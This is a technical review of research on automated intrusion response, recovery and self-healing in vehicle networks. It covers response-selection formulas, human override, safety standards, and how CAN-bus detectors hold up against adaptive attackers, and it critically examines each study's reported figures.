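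Suppose all weights are 1 and an attack has a safety impact of 100 and an operational impact of 1, for a total of 101. At 70 km/h, speed adds 10, so the impact is 111. At 20 km/h it adds nothing. The car can enter safe mode or restart the affected unit:

| Response | Cost | Benefit | Allowed at 70 km/h (impact 111) | Allowed at 20 km/h (impact 101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe mode | 100 + 10 = 110 | 110 | Yes | No |
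| Restart | 10 + 1 = 11 | 20 | Yes | Yes |

Choosing by maximum benefit gives safe mode at 70 km/h and a restart at 20 km/h, while choosing by minimum cost gives a restart at both speeds. Basic additive weighting with equal weights for cost and benefit (w_c = w_b = 0.5) gives safe mode a score of 0.55 and the restart 0.59, so it selects the restart. A small change in an expert's judgement can reverse this decision, since raising the benefit weight to 0.6 and lowering the cost weight to 0.4 gives safe mode 0.64 and the restart 0.51.

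The example also shows a weakness in the formulas. Higher speed raises the impact and so permits more drastic responses, but the formulas don't account for how speed changes a response's drawbacks. Losing a braking function during a restart is far more dangerous at 70 km/h than at 20 km/h, while safe mode is often easier to enter at low speed. Engineers would have to add speed-based limits on responses separately. Equal weights also make a severe privacy leak count as much as a severe threat to life, and the speed tests used only weights of 1 or 0.

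### Checking the choice and trying again

REACT checks a response's preconditions before applying it, because the chosen response may be impossible. For example, a car can't switch to a second sensor if it doesn't have one. An engineer could use the same check to let a brake ECU restart only when the car is standing still.

If the check fails, REACT removes the response from the list and selects again. With a long list, this is faster than checking every response first if the first choice is usable more than half the time, assuming that selecting takes as long as checking. "No action" remains available as a last resort, so the search always ends.

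Software on the affected ECU then carries out the response, and after a set time the detector checks for the attack again. If the attack continues, REACT lowers each of the response's benefit values by one step, from 100 to 10, from 10 to 1 or from 1 to 0. In the example, the benefit of safe mode would fall from 110 to 11, so REACT would next choose the restart, which has a benefit of 20.

If the response worked, REACT restores any values it had lowered earlier and multiplies the benefit weights by random factors between 0.8 and 1.2. The random factors are meant to make the next response harder for an attacker to predict, but in the example they would not change the choice, because safe mode would still have a benefit of at least 88. Hamad and colleagues saw the same result in one test, where the system selected safe mode five times in a row. Larger random changes would make responses less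 predictable but give safety engineers more cases to test.

### What the REACT tests measured

Hamad and colleagues ran REACT on a Raspberry Pi 4 in two scenarios. In one, a manipulated camera image affected acceleration control at 70 km/h. In the other, the infotainment gateway of a stationary car leaked information.

Compiling the list of possible responses took about 4 milliseconds, and the slowest selection method took about 30 milliseconds on average. A car at 130 km/h travels roughly one metre in 30 milliseconds. These times don't include detecting the attack or carrying out the response. Additive weighting used about 11 megabytes of memory, and linear programming used about 19.

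The selection could probably be faster still. REACT picks exactly one response, so it doesn't need a general linear programming solver. It could rule out every response whose cost is too high and pick the one with the highest benefit from the rest.

Hamad and colleagues reject additive weighting for a fully automatic system because it sometimes picked a response that cost more than the attack's impact, even after they had adapted it to take the impact into account. They prefer to choose the main response by maximum benefit and follow-up steps, such as alerting the VSOC, by minimum cost.

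Speed made less difference in the camera scenario than the worked example suggests. The impact rose from 200 at a standstill to 300 at 100 km/h, but each method chose the same response at every speed tested because the impact was already so high at a standstill. The worked example, with speeds of 70 and 20 km/h, shows what the formulas allow, but no test has confirmed it.

REACT's most important assumption is that alarms are reliable. It treats the detector as a black box, and its formulas don't include the probability that an attack is real. Multiplying the impact by this probability would restrict REACT to low-cost responses when an alarm is doubtful. With an impact of 111, a restart with a cost of 11 would then require a probability of at least 10%, and safe mode would require 99%. At the earlier estimate of one real alarm in a thousand, the expected impact would be about 0.1, too low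 to justify either response.

The tests also didn't measure whether the responses work. Hamad and colleagues tested the feedback by declaring every response successful in some runs and unsuccessful in others. In these runs, the software was fast and its choices changed after failures, except when it chose by minimum cost, which ignores benefit.

### Learning a response policy

REACT depends on values that experts assign by hand. Reinforcement learning, which Sedar and Kalalas used for detection, could replace some of this work by letting software try responses in a simulation. *A Risk-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for AI-Driven Intrusion Detection* (Shafiq, Irshad and Sajjad, 2026) describes a system with five possible actions: monitoring, slowing communication, isolating an ECU, entering safe mode, and making an emergency stop.

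A neural network first estimates the probability P that recent CAN traffic contains an attack. The system combines this with the importance of the affected ECU (C), the car's speed (V) and a safety indicator (S):

R = αP + βC + γV + δS, where α + β + γ + δ = 1

Unlike REACT, this formula takes account of doubt about the alarm. A second network then estimates the value Q of each action in the current state s, which is the total reward the system can expect from now on:

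Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + 0.99 r₁ + 0.99² r₂ + …]

The vehicle takes the action with the highest Q-value, an estimate of the future reward from taking that action. The reward is lower when damage remains, the response is slow or control is unsafe. After training, the policy had a mean damage cost of 0.178, about 55% lower than a baseline's 0.393.

However, the baseline only monitored. Any policy that sometimes intervenes should beat it if the reward penalises damage enough. A fairer comparison would include a fixed rule, such as entering safe mode whenever the risk score exceeds 0.5. Normal traffic mostly scored between 0.25 and 0.40 and attacks between 0.70 and 1.00, so this rule would separate the two almost perfectly, and the learned policy may have added little.

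The traffic came from the Car-Hacking recordings, whose attacks are easy to detect, and Shafiq and colleagues simulated the car's speed. The recorded traffic doesn't change when software isolates an ECU, so the 55% measures success under the rules of their simulation rather than crashes prevented.

The published running time is also optimistic. Shafiq and colleagues report about 0.02 milliseconds per sequence, but they used a data-centre graphics processor. A separate timing table lists 0.011 milliseconds per sequence for the detection network, which is the 2.8 milliseconds it took to process a batch divided by the batch size of 256. A car can't wait for a full batch before it decides, so this average doesn't show how quickly it could respond to a single sequence.

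*Communication-Aware Quantum-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Resilient V2X Intrusion Detection and Mitigation* (2026) says that learning is slow because useful feedback is rare. According to *Amplitude-Belief Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Cyber Defense in Partially Observable V2X Networks* (2026), many learned defences assume they can observe the attacker's behaviour or infer it accurately, which is rarely possible in practice.

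### RAIL: partial corrections and a human override

REACT and the system by Shafiq and colleagues each choose one action from a list. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) presents RAIL, which can instead make graded corrections to a self-driving car's steering or speed. A person can take over at any time.

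RAIL looks for three signs of trouble. The car may follow a different curve from the planned one, a collision may be close, or the readings from its laser scanner (LiDAR) may look unusual. It rates each sign rᵢ from 0 to 1 and combines them:

risk = 1 − (1 − 0.3r₁)(1 − 0.4r₂)(1 − 0.3r₃)

If the steering sign is 0.9, the collision sign 0.5 and the LiDAR sign 0, the risk is 1 − 0.73 × 0.80 × 1 = 0.416. This exceeds the threshold of 0.3, so RAIL chooses a "shield", such as a limit on steering or speed, and blends its command with the original one:

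command = (1 − α) × original + α × shield

For example, if the driving software outputs a steering value of 0.20, the shield outputs 0 and α is 0.6, the car steers at 0.08. RAIL learns from experience which shield suits which signs. A choice counts as successful if no person has to take over soon afterwards, and RAIL subtracts a small penalty for large corrections.

Wasif and colleagues write that a single strong sign is enough to raise the risk score. With their published weights, however, an extreme steering or LiDAR anomaly alone brings the score to exactly 0.3, which doesn't exceed the threshold, so RAIL would need at least a slight contribution from another sign before it acted.

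They tested RAIL in a driving simulator with two attacks, one that altered steering and acceleration commands and one that created a phantom obstacle. The table compares it with HAIM-DRL, an earlier system in which a human mentor corrects the driving software during training:

| Attack | System | Reached the goal safely | A person took over | Attack caused a crash or road departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
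| False commands | HAIM-DRL | 62% | 74% | 65% |
| False commands | RAIL | 68% | 37% | 34% |
| Phantom obstacle | HAIM-DRL | 77% | 17% | 20% |
| Phantom obstacle | RAIL | 80% | 3% | 11% |

RAIL halved the number of takeovers under the false-command attack, but a third of the attacks still succeeded. For HAIM-DRL, the shares of drives that reached their goal safely and drives that ended in a crash add up to 127%, even though no drive can do both. The two measures may cover different sets of drives, but the paper's definitions don't explain the discrepancy.

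The false commands entered the system before RAIL's safety layer, so the layer could correct them. An attacker on the CAN bus between the central computer and the steering ECU would act after that layer. The average speed in the normal driving tests was only about 23 km/h, so the results provide little evidence about motorways, where a person has less time to take over.

When Wasif and colleagues replaced RAIL's learned selection with fixed shields, safety violations in normal driving rose from 0.75 to 1.10 per drive, and the success rate fell from 85% to 79%. This is stronger evidence for learned selection than the comparison with a system that only monitors, because both versions of RAIL can intervene.

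### How much authority the software has

These systems also differ in the role they leave for people:

| Authority | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A person | A detector reports an alarm to the VSOC |
| Recommend | A person, after the software proposes an action | An analyst approves a proposed block |
| Act with veto | The software, unless a person intervenes | RAIL corrects the steering, and the driver can take over |
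| Act alone | The software | REACT restarts an ECU |

The driver is often poorly placed to decide. In *Red-Zone*, Hamad and colleagues argue that a security question would distract the driver, who probably doesn't understand the attack anyway. Drivers also need time to react. Cruise-control designs typically allow 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, during which a car at 90 km/h travels 38 to 63 metres. Drivers can stop an unnecessary correction that lasts longer than their reaction time, but they can't prevent it from starting.

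Ben Othmane, Konapalli and Mareedu (2026), in *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems*, give the software full authority in a narrow case. Their cruise control normally keeps a safe distance from the car ahead:

d = hv + v² / (2a)

The first term is the distance the car covers during the reaction time h, and the second is its braking distance at a deceleration of a. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with h = 1.5 seconds and a = 3.4 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 37.5 + 91.9 = 129.4 metres. If an attacker falsifies the speed reading and the detector catches this within 1.5 seconds, the car has travelled at most 37.5 metres. It then brakes automatically and still has the 91.9 metres it needs to stop.

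Ben Othmane and colleagues prove that this avoids a collision, but only for a detector that makes no errors. The proof also assumes that the car doesn't speed up before the detector notices the attack, although unsafe acceleration is one of the dangers they set out to prevent. In their simulations of imperfect detectors, the time before a crash rose sharply once accuracy exceeded about 95%.

False alarms are the larger problem. The alarm stays on once raised, so one false alarm would stop a car travelling at 90 km/h in a little over seven seconds. The simulation includes only that car and the one ahead, so it can't show whether a vehicle behind would hit the braking car. The counting method that Blevins and colleagues tested raised about 70 false alerts a minute, so a car using it would begin to brake almost as soon as the driver switched on cruise control.

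*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, 2026) proposes giving the car and roadside equipment different authority over V2X messages. The car has 10 milliseconds to accept a message, drop it, quarantine it or escalate it to the roadside equipment. It drops only messages that fail firm checks, such as certificate validation, and escalates doubtful ones. The roadside equipment then has up to 50 milliseconds to compare a doubtful message with what other vehicles observe. If at least one of them confirms the reported hazard, the equipment accepts the message. Otherwise, it drops the message and warns the car that escalated it.

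This protects against an isolated false warning, but it could also suppress a true one from the first car to reach a patch of ice. Medam proposes the design without simulations or tests, so nobody knows how often it would suppress true warnings.

### What functional safety implies

According to Medam, no automotive cybersecurity standard specifies what a security system may do without human authorisation. Medam suggests that early systems may have to only escalate messages, with people confirming each drop or quarantine. But in dense traffic, a person could not confirm these decisions before the messages became outdated.

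Safety standards still affect how a vehicle chooses a response. ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how well the people involved can control it. These ratings determine a safety level from A to D, where D has the strictest requirements.

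A response system that can brake the car or disable an ECU can create new hazards, which engineers have to include in the safety analysis. Sudden hard braking on a motorway could cause severe injuries, and the driver behind may be unable to avoid a crash. Software that can command such braking would therefore face strict requirements, which are hard to meet with a large neural network. One solution is to put a simple, separately tested program between the response system and the brakes to limit how hard and how long the car may brake.

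The standard also requires engineers to define a safe state for hazards and a way to reach it in time. A vehicle can safely switch off its radio at any speed, but switching off power steering in a bend is dangerous. Isolating a steering ECU therefore can't be the default response, even if the detector reports with full confidence that an attacker controls it.

ISO 26262 gives a level D target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. The better-documented detector in Häckel and colleagues' prototype raised about one false alarm an hour. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a learned detector can raise a false alarm when all its hardware works correctly. Another standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from systems that work as designed but perform inadequately. Still, the gap between the figures suggests that no current detector should be able to trigger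 a dangerous response by itself.

### What production cars do

Little evidence has been published about automatic responses in cars on sale. Hamad and colleagues write that the car usually reports to a vehicle security operations center (VSOC) and waits for an update. Medam writes that existing detectors for vehicle networks flag anomalies for later review but take no protective action. Both descriptions rest mainly on research papers, so a manufacturer may already use automatic responses that it has not published.

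Shafiq works for the carmaker Lucid Motors, but the study used public recordings and doesn't say that Lucid's cars contain such a system. The other response systems ran on small computers or in simulators, apart from Medam's, which exists only as a design. Häckel and colleagues' converted Seat car came closest to normal use.

Production cars already contain some simpler parts of an automatic response. Gateways block certain messages according to fixed rules, and many cars have a "limp-home" mode that reduces engine power after faults such as a sensor failure. A manufacturer could connect an intrusion detector to these functions, which engineers have already tested for ordinary faults, before letting software choose among 33 responses.

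## Self-healing: restoring function after an attack

A limp-home mode can get a car to the side of the road, but the car still doesn't fully work. Self-healing would also restore the lost function without a person directing the repair. Much of the research published as self-healing stops before that step, and very few tests have measured a return to normal service.

### What counts as healing

Adaptive cruise control uses the distance to the car ahead to set its own speed. If an attacker falsifies this distance, the car can respond in four ways:

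| Response | What the car does | What the driver has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Discards the false readings | No distance reading |
| Failing over | Switches to a second sensor | Cruise control, but no spare |
| Failing safe | Slows down and switches cruise control off | A safe car without cruise control |
| Self-healing | Removes the cause, checks the sensor and resumes | Cruise control and the spare |

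The first three can be steps towards the fourth, but none of them removes the attacker.

Researchers use the term more loosely. *Algorithms for Self-Healing Networks* (2013) defines self-healing as keeping certain properties of a network within desirable bounds during failures or attacks, with the network's own nodes starting and carrying out the repair. In *Robust Safety for Autonomous Vehicles through Reconfigurable Networking* (2018), the term includes finding another route when a link in the car fails, even without an attack. The paper also cites IBM's expectation that autonomous cars would have self-healing mechanisms by 2025.

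*Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys 30 papers on machines that combine software with physical parts, and defines recovery as bringing the machine's physical state back to a chosen target condition. Parking on the hard shoulder can be such a target, so a car may "recover" by this definition while its software is still compromised. *RIPOSTE* (Jolak, Rosenstatter and colleagues, 2022) defines recovery more strictly, as returning a system to the desired state, and distinguishes it from mitigation, which keeps the system running, possibly in a worse state. By that standard, most of the experiments below measured mitigation.

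### From containment to normal service

A complete recovery has five stages:

| Stage | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the affected part | The source of the attack and a way to cut it off | The source is unknown, or the car needs its data |
| Keep the car controllable | A spare, an estimate or a simpler driving mode | No spare exists, or the spare has the same flaw |
| Restore trusted software or settings | A clean copy and a protected way to install it | The clean copy still has the flaw that let the attacker in |
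| Check that the attack has ended | Evidence from outside the affected part | An isolated ECU is quiet whether or not it is clean |
| Return to normal service | A rule for when and how to resume | The car resumes too early, or never |

The stages can interfere with one another. If a car is driving itself to the hard shoulder and its steering commands cross the compromised bus, the attacker can disturb the manoeuvre. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) treats this problem mathematically, defining a system as recoverable only if every state in which it might detect an attack has some path to a safe region that gives the attacker no further chance to interfere.

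Researchers have paid the least attention to the last two stages. A manufacturer might, for example, require a restored radar to agree with the camera for ten seconds before cruise control resumes. A longer trial period reduces the risk of letting the attack back in, but leaves the driver without the function for longer after every false alarm.

### Replacing a suspect reading with an estimate

If the car knows how it moves, it can calculate what a sensor ought to report. In the simplest case, the next state follows from the present one:

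xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ

Here x is the physical state, such as position and speed, u is the control command, and A and B describe how the vehicle responds. The software regularly saves a trusted state, called a checkpoint, and the commands that followed it. When the detector flags a sensor, the software starts from the checkpoint and applies the equation repeatedly until it reaches the present. *A Framework for Checkpointing and Recovery of Hierarchical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) calls this roll-forward recovery.

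The checkpoint must predate the attack, but an alarm doesn't show when the attack began. If the software keeps two seconds of history and the detector takes three seconds to detect a slow drift, every saved reading is already false. Lu and colleagues found only one work that tried to determine when a sensor attack had started.

Other sensors can help, but only while enough of them are sound. For linear systems with a known model, Lu and colleagues report that the largest number of corrupted sensors an estimator can correct for is:

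q = ⌈p/2 − 1⌉

where p is the number of sensors and the brackets mean rounding up. With five sensors the limit is two, and with three it is one. With two sensors it is zero, because the car can see that they disagree but not which one is false. The sensors don't have to be identical. A camera, a radar and a laser scanner can all measure the distance to an obstacle, so a car may have more spares than its parts list suggests. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) judges two earlier recovery methods ineffective once an attack affects several sensors at once.

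### How long an estimate stays safe

Suppose a car follows another at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) with a gap of 40 metres. An attacker changes the distance reading to 80 metres, so cruise control would speed up to close the gap. The detector flags the reading, and the car replaces it with an estimate:

d(t + Δt) = d(t) + (v_lead − v_own) Δt

In their cruise-control study, Ben Othmane and colleagues use this equation to estimate the gap to the car ahead. Without the distance sensor, the car can still measure its own speed but has to assume that the car ahead keeps its last known speed. The two speeds were equal, so the estimated gap stays at 40 metres.

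If the last known speed difference was wrong by e, and the car ahead has been braking at a rate b since the last trusted reading, the estimate is wrong by:

error = e t + ½ b t²

| Time since last trusted reading | Speed difference wrong by 0.5 m/s | Car ahead slows at 1 m/s² | Car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.3 m | 0.1 m | 0.8 m |
| 1 s | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 3 m |
| 2 s | 1 m | 2 m | 12 m |
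| 3 s | 1.5 m | 4.5 m | 27 m |

The estimate is good for several seconds in steady traffic, but in hard braking it becomes dangerous long before the error reaches 40 metres. If both cars brake equally hard but the second starts T seconds later, it travels 25T metres further before it stops. It therefore has to start braking within 40 / 25 = 1.6 seconds to avoid a collision. After 1.6 seconds the error is only 7.7 metres, and the estimated gap still looks comfortable.

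If detection takes 0.3 seconds of this time, 1.3 seconds remain, which is too short for a driver who needs 1.5 to 2.5 seconds to react. The car can gain time by slowing gently while it relies on the estimate. Braking at 2 m/s² from the last trusted reading would extend the limit from 1.6 to about 2.7 seconds. If a camera can supply a trustworthy distance before then, cruise control can continue. Otherwise the car has to fail safe by continuing to slow down.

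### Estimates in simulated drones and cars

An ordinary controller may control a vehicle poorly when it receives estimates instead of measurements. Lu and colleagues therefore distinguish "shallow" recovery, which corrects the input but keeps the usual controller, from "deep" recovery, which switches to a controller designed to return the vehicle to its target state.

*SpecGuard* (2024) tested the two parts of deep recovery, reconstructed positions and a recovery controller, by removing one at a time on simulated robotic vehicles, with 1,200 missions per experiment. In one mission, a drone received false satellite positions for 15 seconds. Using reconstructed positions, it crashed with its original controller but completed the manoeuvre with the recovery controller. The recovery controller alone couldn't cope with the variety of attacks. These experiments measured recovery in the sense of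 regaining control, although a drone in open air has more room for error than a car in traffic.

Ben Othmane and colleagues looked at estimates for adaptive cruise control in March 2026 and decided against relying on them. Their car filters its speed readings as follows:

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

K, which ranges from 0 to 1, determines how much weight the filter gives the reading. Replacing a suspect reading with the prediction is equivalent to setting K to 0. Ben Othmane and colleagues call this "fragile" because false readings may arrive more often than genuine ones and the attack may last a long time. In their design, an alarm makes the car brake instead.

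In one simulation, a car started 10% further from the car ahead than the required safe distance. The attack added a constant amount to the reported speed for a fixed period. With only the filter, the gap first widened and then shrank almost to zero. With a detector, the gap stayed well above the safe distance in a run of 1,000 time steps. Repeated runs gave broadly the same result, but the simulation seems to represent the detector by its accuracy alone, without running a trained model on CAN traffic.

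The study measured whether the cars collided but not recovery, which the design rules out because the alarm stays on once raised. In the successful run, the gap grew because one car kept braking while the one ahead drove away.

### Moving a function to another computer

If an ECU is compromised, another computer may be able to take over its work. The backup needs spare capacity, a copy of the program, and access to the same sensors and motors. A function that controls a motor through dedicated wires can't move unless the backup is also wired to that motor. *Dynamic Service-Orientation for Software-Defined In-Vehicle Networks* (2023) points out that activating a backup also requires changes to the network so that messages reach the new location.

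Häckel and colleagues tested this in their converted Seat Ateca. They packed applications into containers, which hold a program together with everything it needs to run, and spread them over three computers. On command from the cloud centre, management software started an application on a different computer:

| Step | Average time |
|---|---|
| Choose the new computer | 124 ms |
| Prepare the network and pass on instructions | 590 ms |
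| Create the container | 703 ms |
| Register the application with the communication service | 8 ms |

The total time averaged about 1.4 seconds, with a maximum of 1.7. A car at 130 km/h travels about 62 metres in the longer time. With 50 idle containers on each computer, the management software used about half the processor and 30% of the memory on the controlling computer, and it took two to four minutes to settle after a restart. Häckel and colleagues conclude that cars would need a lighter version of the software.

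Of these tests, this one came closest to measuring recovery in a real vehicle. Timing stopped when the moved application registered, so the test measured how fast a program can restart elsewhere, not whether the function gave correct results afterwards or whether the attacker was gone.

Moving a program doesn't remove its flaws, so an attacker who got in once may do so again. Lu and colleagues describe BFT++, a design that makes the copies differ, for example by running them on different types of processor or arranging their memory differently, so that one malicious input is less likely to defeat them all. Such variety costs money. Rosenstatter (2021), in *On the Secure and Resilient Design of Connected Vehicles*, notes that cars contain up to 150 ECUs with little computing power, and that upgrading them all for security directly affects the manufacturer's revenue.

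In the process described by IAV, the engineering company that worked on the Seat prototype, algorithms recognise the threat and staff then put the car into a kind of quarantine. The car moves essential services to other computers and may switch off non-essential ones, such as traffic information, until engineers finish an update.

### Rerouting traffic through a software-defined network

In a software-defined network, a central program called the controller gives the switches their rules, such as "forward camera data to the display" or "discard everything from this port", whereas each switch in an ordinary network determines where to send messages on its own. The controller can change the rules while the car is running, so it can cut off a suspect device or send traffic along another path.

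Rerouting can fully restore service after a cable breaks if there is a second cable. It is less useful when the sender is compromised, because every path from that sender delivers the same false data. The controller then has to connect the receiver to a different source.

Häckel and colleagues installed 39 fixed rules on one switch in the Seat and 43 on the other, matching the car's known communication. When they scanned the network as an intruder might, they found no devices or services. But the rules can't stop false data that travels along a permitted route. To test the in-car response, the team flooded the video connection between a camera and the infotainment system, and the controller stopped the flood by deleting that connection from both switches. This presumably ended the camera picture too, since the false packets shared the connection with the genuine video. The test measured containment.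 Häckel and colleagues say that the network can only block malicious traffic, while moving an application can re-establish communication.

The controller can also fail or come under attack. In the Seat, the fixed rules remain on the switches as a fallback. A second controller on standby would help but would add cost.

In June 2025, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues combined a software-defined network with a learned detector in *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness*. They took 1,904 seconds of attack-free traffic from a Kia Soul, decoded 20 signals that brake-related ECUs use, and cut the recording into 1,894 overlapping ten-second windows. In half of the windows, they replaced one second of data with false values. They trained a recurrent neural network to classify the windows and simulated the response in a network with six ECUs. When the detector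 found an attack, the controller diverted the suspect messages to storage and alerted the driver.

The detector classified 188 of the 189 test windows correctly (99.47%). Recall was 1.00 and precision 0.99, so the single error was a false alarm among roughly 95 normal windows. With one new window a second, as in the dataset, that rate would produce about 38 false alarms an hour, and each could divert genuine messages from the brakes. The true rate could be quite different, because neighbouring windows share nine of their ten seconds. Unless Dang and colleagues kept neighbouring windows together when they split the data, most of the test material was also in the training data.

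The response looks very fast:

| Part of the process | Average time |
|---|---|
| Sending the message | 5.4 ms |
| Running the detector | 1.6 ms |
| Changing the network rule | 0.8 ms |
| Total | 7.8 ms |

Dang and colleagues conclude that the system wouldn't disturb normal operation because the total, 1.6 milliseconds, is shorter than the 10 milliseconds between messages. However, that total includes only computing time. They don't report the time from the first false message to the alarm, which may be far longer for a detector that examines ten seconds of traffic.

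The study measured detection and diversion, but not recovery. The system supplies no substitute for the diverted values, so the brake ECUs would have to operate without them. A physical CAN bus has no switch that every frame must pass through, so a carmaker would have to rebuild the network to use this response.

### Restarting from verified code

An ECU with malicious software needs its old software back. Dafoe, Chen and Chen (2026), in *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs*, divide this repair into two steps. A rollback restores the previous good version in the ECU's storage, which the ECU can do at once. The malicious version keeps running in memory until the ECU restarts, and restarting a brake ECU at the wrong moment could cause a crash. Their system, DACER, therefore lets each ECU start its own rollback but leaves the restart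 to the car's main controller:

1. A protected area of the ECU's processor regularly checks random parts of the stored software.
2. If a check fails, the storage chip's own controller restores the previous version.
3. Every two seconds, the ECUs in one part of the car challenge one ECU chosen at random. If it has failed its own check, its protected area withholds the correct answer.
4. The ECUs that notice this report it to the main controller.
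5. The main controller chooses a moment for the restart and triggers it through a separate, protected connection.

Checking only parts of the software saves time. An ECU typically has to start within 50 to 100 milliseconds, which is too short to verify all of its software first.

Dafoe and colleagues built a test network from six Raspberry Pi computers on a CAN bus. The rollback took 1.3 seconds, and the calculations for each challenge took less than 15 milliseconds each. They then used equations and a simulation to estimate how long a compromised ECU would go unreported in a full-size car. Each ECU checks itself every four seconds, and they assume that a check finds malicious software 98.2% of the time. A zone contains 20 ECUs, of which one faces a challenge every two seconds. The average waiting times are:

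own check: 4 / 0.982 − 2 ≈ 2.1 s

challenge: 20 × 2 − 1 = 39 s

The subtractions account for an attack starting, on average, halfway between two checks. The sum is about 41 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels almost 1.5 kilometres. Nearly all of this time is spent waiting for the ECU's turn to be challenged, so challenging eight ECUs at a time would cut the total to about six seconds. The 98.2% is an assumption, and the real figure would depend on how much of the software the attacker had changed.

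The 41 seconds cover the time until the main controller learns of the problem. Dafoe and colleagues do not specify when a restart is safe. They suggest that a self-driving car could first drive to a safe place, while other cars might ask the driver to pull over and restart the ECU by hand. If the main controller is compromised, the driver has to restart it. The hardware tests measured individual repair steps, not the full cycle from infection to restored function, and did not involve a moving car.

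Lu and colleagues describe a partial solution to the timing problem, in which a small, thoroughly tested backup controller keeps the vehicle stable while the main one restarts. A later version of this design calculates how long the vehicle would stay within safe limits under the worst possible attack, and restarts components only within that time. For example, suppose a car has half a metre to spare in its lane and a compromised steering ECU accelerates it sideways at 2 m/s². If the backup can steer back equally hard, it must take over within half a second to keep the car in its lane. A restart of 0.1 seconds fits into that time, but the 1.4 seconds that the Seat needed to move an application would not.

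Verified code can still be insecure. The previous version probably contains the flaw that let the attacker in, so the car remains vulnerable until the manufacturer corrects that flaw. The manufacturer signs the corrected software, and the car checks the signature before installing it. UN Regulation No. 156 covers these update processes. The car can install the update automatically, but people still have to find the flaw and write the correction.

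These methods work only if the repair mechanism itself is sound. DACER relies on the processor's protected area and the storage controller being secure. According to Lu and colleagues, every recovery paper in their survey assumes the recovery module is perfectly safe.

### Self-healing between vehicles

Claims about self-healing vehicular networks have even less evidence behind them. *Algorithms for Self-Healing Networks* presents a general theory in which an attacker removes nodes one after another and the remaining nodes add links to keep the network connected. Vehicles, however, can only link to nodes within radio range. A repaired route can also carry a false braking warning as easily as a genuine one, so the network still needs misbehaviour detection and certificate revocation.

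*Error Correction Coding Meets Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) illustrates a mathematical model with self-driving cars and a shared "vehicular cloud", where supervisors help failed cars recover. Such a model can describe how failures and repairs spread, but a car with a compromised brake ECU would still need one of the mechanisms described above.

Central control of a vehicular network makes rerouting easier but creates a larger target for attackers. *An Explainable Ensemble-based Intrusion Detection System for Software-Defined Vehicle Ad-hoc Networks* (2023) warns that an attacker who takes over the controller could send malicious commands to devices across the network. The repair mechanism can also cause problems without an attack. *Algorithms for Self-Healing Networks* recounts that Skype blamed an outage on failures in its "self-healing mechanisms".

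RIPOSTE, a system by Jolak and colleagues, uses test results from one car to protect another instead of repairing links. A car under attack sends a request to a server, which has an identical car in a workshop try several responses. The server then sends the first car the response that worked best. Jolak and colleagues tested the design in a simulation. They also asked four security and safety experts to assess it, and the experts judged it "slightly unsafe".

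## How detectors and automatic responses fare against attackers who adapt

Most of the scores reported so far come from attacks that did not account for a detector. An adaptive attacker knows or guesses that a detector is present and changes behaviour accordingly. This can lower recall, and if the car responds automatically, the attacker can also use the response to cause harm.

### Why a test on recordings gives no guarantee

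A detector tested on a recording faces a fixed set of attacks. Suppose an attack has 1,000 equally effective variants and the detector catches 990 of them. If the recording contains a random sample of variants, recall will be about 99%. An attacker who knows which ten variants the detector misses will use only those, and recall will fall to zero. Against an attacker with partial knowledge, recall will be somewhere in between. The review *AI-Enabled Hardware-in-the-Loop Validation for Automotive Cybersecurity* likewise warns that high accuracy on unmodified data doesn't show that a detector is robust against an adaptive attacker.

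A detector can fail in four ways:

| Failure | What happens | Effect on an automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attack | The detector scores an altered attack as normal | No response starts |
| Provoked false alarm | The attacker makes the detector flag traffic that is otherwise harmless | The response may disable a healthy function |
| Corrupted training data | The detector learns from data that the attacker has influenced | Responses fail in the cases the attacker chose |
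| Slow change absorbed as normal | A detector that keeps learning gradually accepts altered traffic | The response starts late or never |

### Losses with and without knowledge of the detector

Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, tested six detectors that read CAN payloads. Four predict the next message, one is a simple network that judges each message separately, and one, CANdito, is an autoencoder that the same research group had developed. The attacker already controls a device on the bus and has one of three levels of knowledge. The table gives average recall on altered attacks:

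| Detector | Attacker knows the detector and its training data | Attacker has only the training data | Attacker has neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 35% | 52% | 51% |
| Four predictors | 45% to 49% | 62% to 64% | 62% to 64% |
| CANdito | 71% | 72% | 73% |

Knowing the exact detector helped the attacker a lot, but having only its training data was hardly better than having neither. Even an attacker with neither was assumed to have recordings from a similar car. In the experiment, these came from the same dataset as the detector's training data, so a real outsider would probably do worse.

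The paper's headline losses, up to 60% when the attacker has full knowledge of the detector and up to 43% when the attacker has none, are percentage points of recall. With full knowledge, the attacker cut a predictor's recall on random false values from 84% to 24%. With none, the attacker cut the simple network's recall from 51% to 8% on an attack that pushes a signal to its minimum. Both figures come from the more difficult of two datasets. On the other, Car-Hacking, an attacker with no knowledge caused a larger loss in one test, reducing recall from 100% to 15%.

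The finding that autoencoders resist attackers better rests mainly on CANdito. But in one case, an attacker with the training data cut CANdito's recall on false gear messages in the Car-Hacking dataset from 100% to 14%.

Some alterations made attacks easier to detect, by up to 17 points. Longari and colleagues suggest that an attacker with limited knowledge may make the attack more noticeable by altering it. But in the test with the largest increase, the average size of the alteration rounds to zero, so a difference in the baseline may explain part of the result.

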